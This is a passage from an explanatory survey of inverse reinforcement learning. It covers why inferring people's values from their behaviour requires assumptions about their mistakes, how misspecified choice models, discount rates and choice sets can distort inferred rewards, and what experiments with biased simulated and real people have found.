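In a reply to Armstrong, Shah suggests another way to recognise a bias, by checking whether it recurs across many different goals. Suppose Alice also leaves her tax return, her thesis and her sister's birthday present to the last day. An analyst who has learned that she procrastinates needs only one new number for each task, for how much she cares about it, while an analyst who uses the greedy planner needs a new reward for every day of each task. Shah proposes judging a planner by how simple it makes the reward functions for tasks the analyst hasn't seen yet.

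The greedy and anti-greedy planners do badly on this measure, and a new goal can't explain new behaviour under the indifferent planner. Shah expects only the believable pair and its reversed counterpart to remain. To choose between those two, he would assume that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational on simple tasks.

This is a good answer to the claim that a greedy Alice is as plausible as any other, because it favours planners that explain something new. But someone has to divide Alice's life into tasks with separate goals. If all her behaviour counts as one task, there is no new task to test the planner on, and Shah agrees that the answer is less clear in that case. He considers assuming that people plan in hierarchies, which would restore the separate tasks, but finds this unsatisfying.

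Recurrence also doesn't distinguish mistakes from values, since the politeness of the guest who leaves the last apple recurs too. On Shah's measure, the simplest explanation puts her politeness in the planner, next to Alice's procrastination, because it works the same way whatever food she likes. An assistant that treated everything in the planner as a bias would then treat her politeness as a mistake and hand her the last apple.

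### Complete data without a list of mistakes

In an essay on what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", Christiano imagines an analyst with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The analyst must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open even with these advantages.

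This table is already perfectly accurate, so modellers can't improve it in the usual way, by making it more accurate. An assistant that follows it can only do what the person would have done, so if it managed Alice's calendar, it would schedule the task for day nine. To serve her better than she serves herself, the assistant has to know that her delay is a mistake and her wish to finish is not, but the table doesn't identify mistakes. That is why Christiano regards the model of people's errors as central to the problem rather than a refinement to add later.

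He accepts that simple assumptions about error have worked in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doesn't expect a better understanding of the brain to solve the problem. The most principled answer to what the human brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which people don't want an assistant to pursue for them.

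### Normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the analyst needs a normative assumption, meaning a judgement about which goals are likely or what counts as an error. The analyst cannot get this judgement from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are never implies how they ought to be.

More data can't replace such a judgement. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice cares about her task and procrastinates, and a 20% chance that she is the reversed Alice, who wants it to stay undone. Both accounts predict the same action in every situation, so even a lifetime of data would leave the probabilities at 80% and 20%.

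Knowing how someone reaches a decision can provide evidence that behaviour doesn't. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a poker player whose full house loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she decides to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites here, yet they lead to the same call. If an observer could look inside her head and find a calculation of card probabilities, the first explanation would seem right, but the observer would still be assuming that what looks like a probability of winning plays that role in her thinking.

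Some normative assumptions are so modest that hardly anyone would reject them. One is that the digits of a social security number don't make chocolate any better, so if they affect what someone will pay for it, that is a bias. Broome's rule about when two outcomes count as different is a more contested assumption. People often agree about who is being irrational, and Mindermann and Armstrong argue that they must therefore share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

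Boltzmann rationality is also a normative assumption, and a much stronger one. It treats only random variation as error, so it attributes any systematic pattern in someone's choices to what they want. A more realistic choice model would be a better normative assumption, but still an assumption. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, and that an error-free model is unrealistic except perhaps in very narrow domains.

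Asking people what they value does not avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and the analyst has to decide how much weight to give them. Shah observes that he would be happy to have his biases removed, which suggests a test for telling biases apart from values. But if Alice says she wishes she had started on day one and then puts off the next task as well, the analyst must choose between what she says and what she does. Shah warns that when the two disagree, behaviour is sometimes the better guide to what a person values.

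## How wrong can the choice model be before the inferred reward misleads?

Nobody expects a choice model to match people exactly, so inverse reinforcement learning can reveal what people want only if a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward. In some theorems, a tiny error in the choice model can reverse the inferred preferences, while in others small errors have small effects. These results are compatible because they allow different reward functions and measure the effects of errors differently.

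### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023) call an assumed choice model robust to an error if every reward function that reproduces the person's behaviour under that model is equivalent to the person's true reward function. They also require that at least one reward function reproduces the behaviour under the model.

An inferred reward can be equivalent to the true reward by two standards. The weaker standard requires both rewards to make the same policies optimal, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when an assistant can't achieve the best outcome and has to choose among lesser ones.

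The optimality model is not robust to any error by either standard. It assumes that the actions someone takes are the best ones and that all other actions are worse. Whenever that assumption is false, the inferred reward makes the wrong policies optimal.

Boltzmann rationality tolerates much more error. It recovers the right optimal policies whenever the best action in each state is also the most likely one and every action has a nonzero probability, however the mistakes are distributed. Suppose a walker takes the wrong turn 10% of the time, regardless of how much it reduces the reward. On one walk the wrong turn reduces the reward by 0.1, and on another by 10. A Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ infers a loss of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ on both walks, so it identifies the right turn each time. But it fails the stricter standard. An assistant that relied on these inferred losses and could prevent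 only one of the two mistakes would have no reason to choose the one that is 100 times worse.

The inferred reward ranks policies correctly only if the noise level is the choice model's only error and the noise is equal in every state. A wrong $\beta$ then only rescales the inferred rewards, which doesn't change the ranking. For someone who is careful in the morning and careless in the evening, the model can meet the weaker standard but not this stricter one. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a model is robust to exactly those errors that have the same effect as a harmless change to the reward.

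The maximum-entropy model also gets the ranking right if only its noise setting is wrong. Skalse argues in a 2025 thesis that many other choice models should tolerate this kind of error, because in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, it must also depend on their size. If it didn't, we could shrink any reward function almost to zero without changing behaviour, so every reward function would have to produce the same behaviour as a reward of zero.

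### When the best action is not the likeliest

Procrastination breaks the weaker condition as well. Alice, the procrastinator, would do slightly better by working on any of the first eight days than by waiting. But she usually waits, so on those days her likeliest action isn't her best one. If she waits 90% of the time, a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ infers that waiting is worth 2.2 more to her than working. If the analyst lets the reward depend freely on the day, the model can fit this behaviour perfectly by inventing a pleasure in waiting, which makes the wrong policy optimal. (Steinhardt and Evans's model couldn't invent this pleasure, because the only reward it had to infer was the one for finishing.)

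The size of the bias matters less than whether it makes the wrong action more likely than the right one. The model would still identify the right turn if the walker took the wrong one 49% of the time, but it would misread Alice's preferences even if she waited only 51% of the time. Alice's case depends on calling her delay a mistake. If we judged her by her own impatient valuation on each day, waiting would be the best action, and she would meet the condition.

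A standard choice model can also break the condition. Suppose one road leads to a single cafe worth 1, and another leads to a square with four cafes worth 0.5 each. A maximum-entropy agent with an entropy weight of 1 gets a bonus of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for choosing evenly among the four. Ignoring discounting, the square is worth 1.89 to the agent, which goes there 71% of the time. A Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ would infer that the cafes on the square are worth 0.89 more than the single cafe, although each is actually worth 0.5 less.

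### Nearly the same behaviour, opposite preferences

The 2023 results cover only whether two reward functions are equivalent, so they don't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two reward functions are. Subtracting one from the other would not work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing what anyone wants, and two opposite reward functions look almost identical if all their numbers are close to zero.

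They use a distance called STARC instead. They first replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, which leave behaviour unchanged. They then scale both to a length of 1 and take half the length of the difference. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that gives every policy the same value is 0.5 away from every one that doesn't. They also say unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, but the formula gives 0.71 for two at right angles. The distance gives an upper limit on how much an assistant can lose by optimising the wrong reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible results.

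When two actions are worth nearly the same, a small error in the choice model can reverse the inferred preference. If A is worth 0.01 more than B, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks A with probability 0.5025. If A is worth 0.01 less, the probability is 0.4975. The probabilities differ by half a percentage point, but the preferences are opposite, so the STARC distance is 1. It would take about 160,000 choices for a share of 0.5025 to be two standard errors above one half. Even unlimited data would not help if the choice model were slightly wrong. If the person prefers A but B is always on the right, a slight habit of choosing the option on the right is enough to make the analyst infer a preference for B.

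Skalse and Abate prove that for every continuous choice model, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, and any positive threshold, some pair of opposite reward functions produces policies that differ by less than that threshold. So even a very small bound on the model's prediction error can't guarantee a STARC distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards.

They accept that the simplest version of the problem, in which the person hardly cares about anything, may be rare. They show that considering only reward functions above a certain size does not solve the problem, because two nearly indifferent people can also have large rewards that cancel out, such as a strong liking for a corner and an equally strong dislike of leaving it. Their reward functions pass the size test, though their opposite preferences remain as faint as before. To exclude such people, the minimum size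 would have to apply to what remains after the analyst removes the shaping. Skalse agrees that suitable assumptions about the true reward could rule out the near-zero cases.

Very strong preferences cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a person faces two separate decisions. Under one reward function, a mistake lowers the reward by 10 in the first decision and by 20 in the second. Under another, these amounts are swapped. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ chooses correctly more than 99.99% of the time in both decisions under either function. The behaviour is almost identical, but a different mistake is worse under each function, and the STARC distance between them is 0.32.

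### A discount rate that is off by a hundredth

In 2023 Skalse and Abate also proved that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the analyst assumes the wrong discount rate. Their 2024 paper shows that even a slightly wrong rate can give a reward unlike the true one, which they hadn't expected. However close the assumed rate is to the real one, the models can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next.

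Their example has three states. From the first, the agent can go straight to the third or pass through the second on the way. Potential shaping turns any reward function into a second one by adding a bonus for entering the middle state and a penalty for leaving it. At a discount rate of 0.90, a bonus of 900 and a penalty of 1,000 one step later cancel exactly, so both reward functions lead to the same behaviour. At a rate of 0.91, the penalty counts for 910, so the route through the middle state is worth 10 less under the second reward function. If that route was better than the direct one by less than 10 under the first, the best choice changes.

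Suppose the person discounts at 0.91 and the analyst assumes 0.90. The analyst's model treats the two reward functions as identical, so it could return either, although different choices are optimal under them at the person's real rate. Judging everything at 0.90 doesn't solve the problem, because some pairs of true reward functions produce the same behaviour at 0.91 but differ at 0.90, and the analyst can't tell them apart from the person's behaviour. If the gap between the rates is smaller, the same problem arises with a larger bonus and penalty.

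A slightly wrong model of the environment has the same effect, because behaviour reveals only an action's average reward, as with the seats in the cafe. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which a step to the right lands the agent straight ahead or on either diagonal, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of the three squares. Another could give −1 for the square straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the grid stops being slippery, a step to the right always lands the agent straight ahead, which earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

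These examples rely on very strange rewards. To reverse a preference worth 10 when the discount rate is off by 0.01, the agent has to gain 900 on entering a place and lose 1,000 on leaving it. An analyst could reasonably assume that nobody has such rewards, but Skalse finds that the analyst must also restrict the rewards that the algorithm can return. Every plausible reward function has an implausible partner that the data can't distinguish from it, and the algorithm might otherwise return the partner. Such a restriction can work. For instance, if only one step in the environment carries any reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are best. But the restriction does harm if it excludes the person's real reward.

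### The case that small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a worst case. It applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any finite set of observed actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose choice probabilities almost exactly match the assumed model's, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

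In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter determines whether low or high numbers bring more reward. The person likes low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that this bias hardly affects the overall choice probabilities. But the analyst sees only one choice, the number 1, and infers that the person likes high numbers.

Hong and colleagues regard this as contrived, because the bias has to occur exactly at the observed data points. They do require each observed action to be the person's most likely one, but that is a weak condition on a continuous scale, where the curve can be highest at 1 even though the person nearly always picks some other number. More data from the same person would therefore tend to expose the bias, whereas Skalse and Abate's examples mislead even an analyst who knows the policy perfectly.

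Their positive result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward's parameters move away from the values that fit best, the log-probability of the observed choices must fall at least as fast as a parabola with curvature $c$. Under this assumption they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $\tilde\theta$ stands for the inferred parameters, $\theta^*$ for the true ones, and $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those that the assumed model gives for the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits.

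With plenty of data, the assumed model at the true parameters falls short of a perfect fit by $D$ per choice, so no other parameters can improve the fit by more than $D$. If the best-fitting parameters are a distance $d$ away, the parabola means that they must fit better by at least $\frac{c}{2}d^2$. So $\frac{c}{2}d^2$ can't exceed $D$, which is the bound. The largest squared error the bound allows is proportional to $D$, so a modeller has to cut the divergence $D$ to a quarter to halve the allowed error.

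Log-concavity often seems reasonable, since making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a simple counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They suspect that a weaker assumption would be enough.

They then apply the bound to the two errors that worry Skalse and Abate, a wrong discount rate and a wrong model of the environment. In both cases $D$ is at most proportional to the size of the error, but the constant of proportionality can be very large. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a real discount rate of 0.98, assuming 0.97 gives an upper limit of 500 for $D$. For comparison, mistaking an even split for a 66 to 34 split gives a divergence of only 0.054. A limit of 500 guarantees almost nothing,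 so the case for optimism depends more on the experiments.

### Experiments with one unknown number

The first experiments by Hong and colleagues used three small grids. The agent can try to reach a distant goal worth 3 without falling into lava, or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Its moves go astray 30% of the time. The analyst has to infer only the goal's value, which could be anywhere from 1 to 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves go astray, so they headed for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint too readily. The error in the inferred value grew with the divergence between the real and assumed policies, but less than proportionally, and small divergences never produced large errors.

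The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push, and others had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues ran a test on real behaviour in which 10 people played Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers pooled the games, trained one network to imitate them, and treated this imitation as the true human policy. They then inferred the landing pad's position with a series of choice models, each a mixture of a near-optimal player and the imitation. The error in the inferred position fell as the imitation's share of the mixture grew.

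The last model in that series was bound to succeed, because it was made entirely of the imitation, which is the process that generated the data. The steady fall in error along the way is more informative, with no sign that a nearly right model gave a terrible answer. Real progress in modelling people may be less smooth, because a psychologist who adds one bias to a choice model and misses another does not move the model in a straight line towards the true process.

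A more serious limitation is that every experiment fitted a single reward parameter, so the analyst could not infer a feature that doesn't exist. When a player crashes early, the analyst can only conclude that the pad is somewhere else. With a more flexible model, the analyst might conclude that the player likes crashing. In the grids, the waypoint's value is fixed at 1, so a short-sighted agent can lower the inferred value of the goal but can't lead the analyst to infer a special fondness for the waypoint. The experiments are therefore evidence about wrong weights on real features, the mildest kind of spurious latent cause. They don't test whether using a nearly right model would lead an analyst to infer nonexistent features.

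### How both results can be true

The same error can be tiny by the measure that Hong and colleagues use and the largest possible by the STARC measure. Suppose again that A is worth 0.01 more to the person than B, but a faint habit lowers the probability of choosing A to 0.4975. The analyst infers that A is worth 0.01 less than B, so the error is 0.02. Near indifference, $c$ is about 0.25 and $D$ is about 0.00005, so the bound allows an error of 0.02.

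Which measure is more useful depends on how the inferred reward is used. If an assistant picks B for this person once, the loss is only 0.01. But suppose A has one degree more of some feature than B, and a designer uses the inferred reward to decide how much of the feature to build in. The designer might remove 1,000 degrees of it, a loss of 10 for the person. The error in the parameters alone doesn't reveal this risk, and STARC doesn't account for how small the loss from a single choice is.

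The two sides also allow different reward functions. The problem with discount rates arises because some large changes to the reward don't affect behaviour under the assumed model. The likelihood is flat in those directions, so $c$ is zero and the bound doesn't limit the error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a single reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems, and that the optimists don't establish whether log-concavity usually holds. A model with a few well-chosen parameters can satisfy both assumptions. But an analyst who doesn't know in advance what people care about needs a flexible reward function, which tends to make the likelihood flat in some directions.

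Finally, the negative results concern the worst case, while the positive bound concerns an average. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a choice model is not robust if it fails for a single pair of reward functions, even if it works well for nearly all others. They suggest asking instead how likely a large error is, given some distribution of true rewards, but the answer would depend on that distribution. The positive bound averages over data sets and over the states that the person visits, so it doesn't guarantee that an assistant will do well in a new environment. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward parameters rather than in the assistant's performance because some environments magnify small errors in the reward.

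Similar disputes arise outside reward learning. Hong and colleagues cite work on Bayesian inference in which two similar models led to opposite conclusions, and later work in which inference was stable when the models' similarity was measured differently.

### Options the person never had

A choice model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both bags infers that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

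They tested such mistakes in four simulated grids, where a person demonstrates a route to a goal past varying amounts of lava. The person picks the best route from one set, while the robot assumes a different set. Its regret is the true reward it loses compared with a robot that knows which routes the person really had. Negative regret means that the mistake happened to help. Each row of the table averages 24 randomly generated cases:

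| Could the person choose the best route? | Routes the robot assumes | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of the person's routes are missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | The person's routes and some extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some extra | −0.001 |
| No | The person's routes and some extra ones | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some extra | 2.06 |

The effects in the first two rows cancel. The person picks the same route from either set, so swapping the robot's set with the person's reverses the sign of the regret without changing its size. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero whenever each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. This is reassuring only if the robot errs equally often in both directions. If it always assumes too few routes, only the first row applies and nothing offsets the regret.

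The last row contains the severe cases. In one, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot leaves out the other bad route and assumes that the person could have taken several shorter routes with less lava. The chosen route is the worst of those the robot considers, so the robot concludes that the person wants long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth. Such errors are rare but large: the median regret was zero in every row, while the worst case in the last row reached 24.7. The average of 2.06 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.3, because there are so few cases and the values are so extreme.

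The pattern fits the condition that Skalse and Abate found for Boltzmann rationality. If the best option in the robot's model is available, the person picks it, and mistakes about the other options do little damage on average. If it isn't available, the person's most likely choice is no longer the best option in the robot's model.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, since this makes the severe cases less likely. That helps if the person could have taken the best option, but their peanut example shows the danger if the person couldn't. The shopper had noticed only one bag, but the robot assumed they had noticed two, so it inferred the opposite of what they wanted. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people take the word "goal" to mean the end of a walk. The robot assumed that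 the person had also considered one route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal, which led to a regret of 0.67.

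## Have inverse reinforcement learning experiments found invented preferences?

Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has repeatedly inferred the wrong reward for simulated people with biases. The experimenter writes the reward function in a simulation, so these errors are easy to detect. There is much less evidence from real people, because detecting an invented preference requires knowing what the person really wanted. A few experiments gave players a goal, so the intended reward was known, but studies of doctors, drivers and pedestrians have no true reward to compare with the inferred one.

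### Donuts on the way to the cafe

An early experiment by Evans and colleagues used a model that allows for temptation and false beliefs. A walker moves around a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. In one scenario, the walker takes the shortest path towards the cafe but turns into a donut shop on the way. This looks like a mistake whatever the walker wanted. Someone who wanted donuts should have gone to the other branch, which was slightly closer to the start, and someone who wanted the cafe should have kept walking.

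Temptation easily explains the walk. The model gives each restaurant one utility on arrival and another a step later, and discounts both hyperbolically, so that anything $d$ steps away counts for, say, $1/(1+d)$ of its value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, and that the cafe is worth 12 a step after arrival. At the start, the cafe is six steps away and worth 12/8 = 1.5, while the donut shop on the path to it is four steps away and worth 10/5 − 6/6 = 1. The donut shop's other branch, three steps away, is worth 1.3, so the walker heads for the cafe. Three steps later, the cafe is worth 12/5 = 2.4, but the donut shop on the path is worth 10/2 − 6/3 = 3, and the walker goes in.

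From this walk, the model of Evans and colleagues inferred that either the walker's choices are very noisy or the walker gave in to a temptation they hadn't foreseen. In the second case, the walker values the cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to resist the temptation. A model of optimal choice plus noise can explain the walk only as noise, unless it allows the two branches to have different utilities. Then it can also infer that the walker prefers the farther branch, which would be an invented preference if temptation was the real reason.

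Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. In one study, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, and then rated four explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the walk that ended in the donut shop, and avoiding temptation highest for a roundabout walk to the cafe. But in another study, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing earlier walks or knowing whether the walker had accurate information. They gave false beliefs and simple preferences as explanations more often than temptation.

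In a third study, 50 people saw the walker who eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once. Of these people, 54% thought the walker prefers the cafe, close to the model's 0.59. The margin of error was seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split.

In these studies, real people explained the behaviour of a fictional walker. The results show that observers often explain behaviour the way the model does, but they can't show that either is right about anyone's preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

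### Simulated people with known rewards

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage directly by giving simulated people both a known reward and a known bias. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state to a perfect planner:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

For each action, the planner averages the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next state over all possible next states. The value of the current state is the maximum of these averages. Changing different parts of the equation produces different biases. An optimist inflates the probabilities $P$ of good outcomes, a loss-averse person gives negative rewards extra weight, and a short-sighted person has a low discount factor $\gamma$ or plans only a few steps ahead. Replacing the maximum with a softer rule gives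 a Boltzmann-rational person.

Chan and colleagues tested these simulated people in 20 random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. They scored each inference by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. Spreading the probability evenly over the 64 candidates gives a loss of 4.16. An analyst who becomes confident in the wrong candidate can do worse. If the true reward gets a probability of one in a thousand, for example, the loss is 6.9. Inference that assumed Boltzmann rationality could score worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether.

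In one example, a small grid with icy paths and holes has one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead never considers the top reward and goes to the bottom one. A Boltzmann model assumes that the person considered both, so it infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. This inferred preference is false, but it concerns only the relative value of two rewards that exist.

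The same short-sightedness is informative if the analyst knows about it, because it can make behaviour depend more closely on what the person wants. Suppose the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom one is worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner goes to the top in both cases, so their behaviour doesn't show which value the bottom reward has. Someone who plans only five steps ahead heads for the bottom reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0.

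Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in almost the same way under all four. Even an analyst with the correct model of these drivers learned almost nothing from watching them, and the true reward kept a typical probability of 25%. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the typical probability rose to 50%. In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion revealed more about the reward, at some strength, than perfect planning did. But an analyst needs a precise model of the bias to gain this advantage, which nobody has for a real driver.

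### A user with scrambled buttons

In the grid with two rewards, the model could only be wrong about how much each was worth. In an earlier simulation, from *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), the model could place a goal anywhere. The simulated user tries to reach a target on a grid of 49 squares but is wrong about what the buttons do. Pressing "left" might move the user down, for example. Standard IRL assumes that the user knows what each button does, so it treats the press as a decision to move down. Since it fits a separate reward for every square, it can explain such moves by assigning higher rewards to the squares below.

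Reddy and colleagues measured how much of the true reward an agent collects when it pursues the inferred one. Standard IRL did badly. Their method first learned the user's beliefs about the buttons from tasks with known targets, then inferred the reward accurately on new tasks. An algorithm that tried to learn the beliefs and the reward at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs. This experiment comes close to showing an invented goal, but a low score shows only that the inferred reward was a poor guide, not which squares the model inferred the user liked.

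### When the noise level is wrong

Many researchers set the Boltzmann parameter $\beta$, which represents how rational the person is, to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects reward learning in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, and found that overestimating $\beta$ does far more harm than underestimating it.

Setting $\beta$ too high can mislead the analyst because the odds of a mistake shrink exponentially as $\beta$ grows. Suppose someone makes a move worth 2 less than the best one. Under the true reward, the odds of this move against the best one are $e^{-2\beta}$, which is 0.14 if the analyst assumes $\beta = 1$ but only 0.00005 with $\beta = 5$. At $\beta = 5$, a single slip is nearly enough to rule out the true reward, and a false reward that makes the slip look sensible fits much better. Setting $\beta$ too low mostly leaves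 the analyst less certain.

Ghosal and colleagues then gave their simulated people systematic biases and fitted $\beta$ to their behaviour under known rewards before inferring a new reward. In one test, the simulated people were short-sighted and tended to care only about the most intense moments. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, an agent pursuing the inferred reward lost 37% of the possible gain over random behaviour. The loss was 11% with a fitted $\beta$ and 5% with the correct model of both biases, though the margins of error are around ten points. Treating a bias as extra noise can prevent some false inferences, because the model can attribute some mistakes to noise instead of to a preference.

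It didn't help with optimism. In the most extreme cases, no reward function made a Boltzmann model behave like the simulated optimist. When the short-sightedness was severe, the Boltzmann model could reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, but it did so about equally well with every candidate reward, so the inference was still worse than with the correct model. As with the shop's sales, a close fit didn't show that the inferred preference was right.

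### A driver who overlooks ice

A false preference doesn't always fit so well. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who plans perfectly but leaves some objects out of the plan. The driver earns 100 for reaching a goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. Driving on ice has no penalty of its own, but it makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. A driver who tends to overlook ice drives straight over it.

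Standard IRL assumes that the driver has noticed the ice. Banerjee and colleagues supplied it with the true rewards for the goal, cones and cars, then let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, another for ice between cones, the noise level and the discount rate. It could therefore infer that the driver likes ice, but even the best combination of these values fitted the 100 simulated drives poorly. The fitted model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes missed the goal. It also largely avoided one of two ice patches that the driver had used about equally.

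An analyst who compared the two sets of drives would notice that something was missing. But Banerjee and colleagues had looked for a scenario in which IRL fails this way, and they let it use only two bonuses. A model with a separate reward for each square, like the one in the button experiment, might have fitted the drives better and hidden the problem.

They also tested their own method on ten traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. The driver whose biases they inferred was again a trained agent with known biases, and only the surrounding cars followed the paths of real vehicles, so this result is also about simulated behaviour.

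### Players with an assigned goal

Researchers can know what people want in an experiment by giving them a goal. Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Since the goal was known, Reddy and colleagues inferred the players' beliefs about the game's physics instead of their reward, and found that the play made more sense for a slower version of the game. They then built an assistant that calculated what each key press would have achieved in the slower game and tried to produce the same result in the real one. With its help, players landed successfully far more often, and their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

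This experiment can't show a false preference, because the researchers, unlike Hong and colleagues, never inferred a reward from the human games. But they may have inferred a belief the players didn't hold. Without help, the players managed only 18 actions a minute. Someone who knows how fast the game runs but can't keep up might play much like someone who thinks it runs slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to calculate. The assistant could help in either case, so its success doesn't show what the players believed.

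Ghosal and colleagues inferred rewards from seven real people. Each participant played on a grid of coloured tiles and saw how many points each colour was worth. They demonstrated good routes with the arrow keys and compared pairs of computer-generated routes. The researchers repeated this with five different sets of points, and used IRL to infer each set from five demonstrations, five comparisons or a mixture.

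The demonstrations were hard to give because the game took six steps a second, and a player who didn't press a key in time kept sliding in the same direction, perhaps onto a tile they had wanted to avoid. A model that overestimates the player's control would treat the slide as evidence that the player likes the tile's colour. In line with this, setting $\beta$ to 1 gave significantly worse results on demonstrations than using a value fitted to the player's behaviour under the other four sets of points ($p = 0.02$). Players had unlimited time for the comparisons and answered them almost perfectly, and fitting $\beta$ made no significant difference to those results ($p = 0.34$).

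The experiment used real human behaviour with a known target, and the usual assumption made the inferred reward worse. However, the model could only assign values to the four colours, so its errors were wrong weights on real features. Many of the people's mistakes were probably slips under time pressure rather than lasting biases.

Even here, the true reward is known only if the players adopted it. Ghosal and colleagues say their method assumes they can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. They paid participants by the hour, so the players had to care about the points without being paid for them. A player who preferred to finish quickly or try out the controls would have had a different reward function from the one on the screen.

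### Sick employees and doctors

Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because researchers can't assign a reward to the people in hospital records or traffic data, and those people's own reports of what they want may also be biased. With real-world data, researchers can still change an assumption and see whether the inferred reward changes.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) includes such a comparison for employees who fall ill. Each can go to work or stay at home, and can see a doctor or not. The table gives the inferred reward of each choice at the start of an illness, compared with going to work and not seeing a doctor, under three assumed discount rates:

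| Choice | Rate of 0.90 | Rate of 0.95 | Rate of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home, no doctor | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Go to work, see a doctor | −1.51 | −1.32 | −1.05 |
| Stay at home, see a doctor | −1.56 | −1.09 | −0.40 |

At a rate of 0.90, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.43, so it is unclear whether employees prefer staying at home to working. At 0.99, the interval runs from 0.35 to 1.37, and they clearly seem to prefer staying at home. All three columns describe the same behaviour, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed rate. An analyst who picked the wrong rate would report a preference that is too strong or too weak. But the estimates all have the same sign, so the error is much milder than the worst cases that Skalse and Abate constructed.

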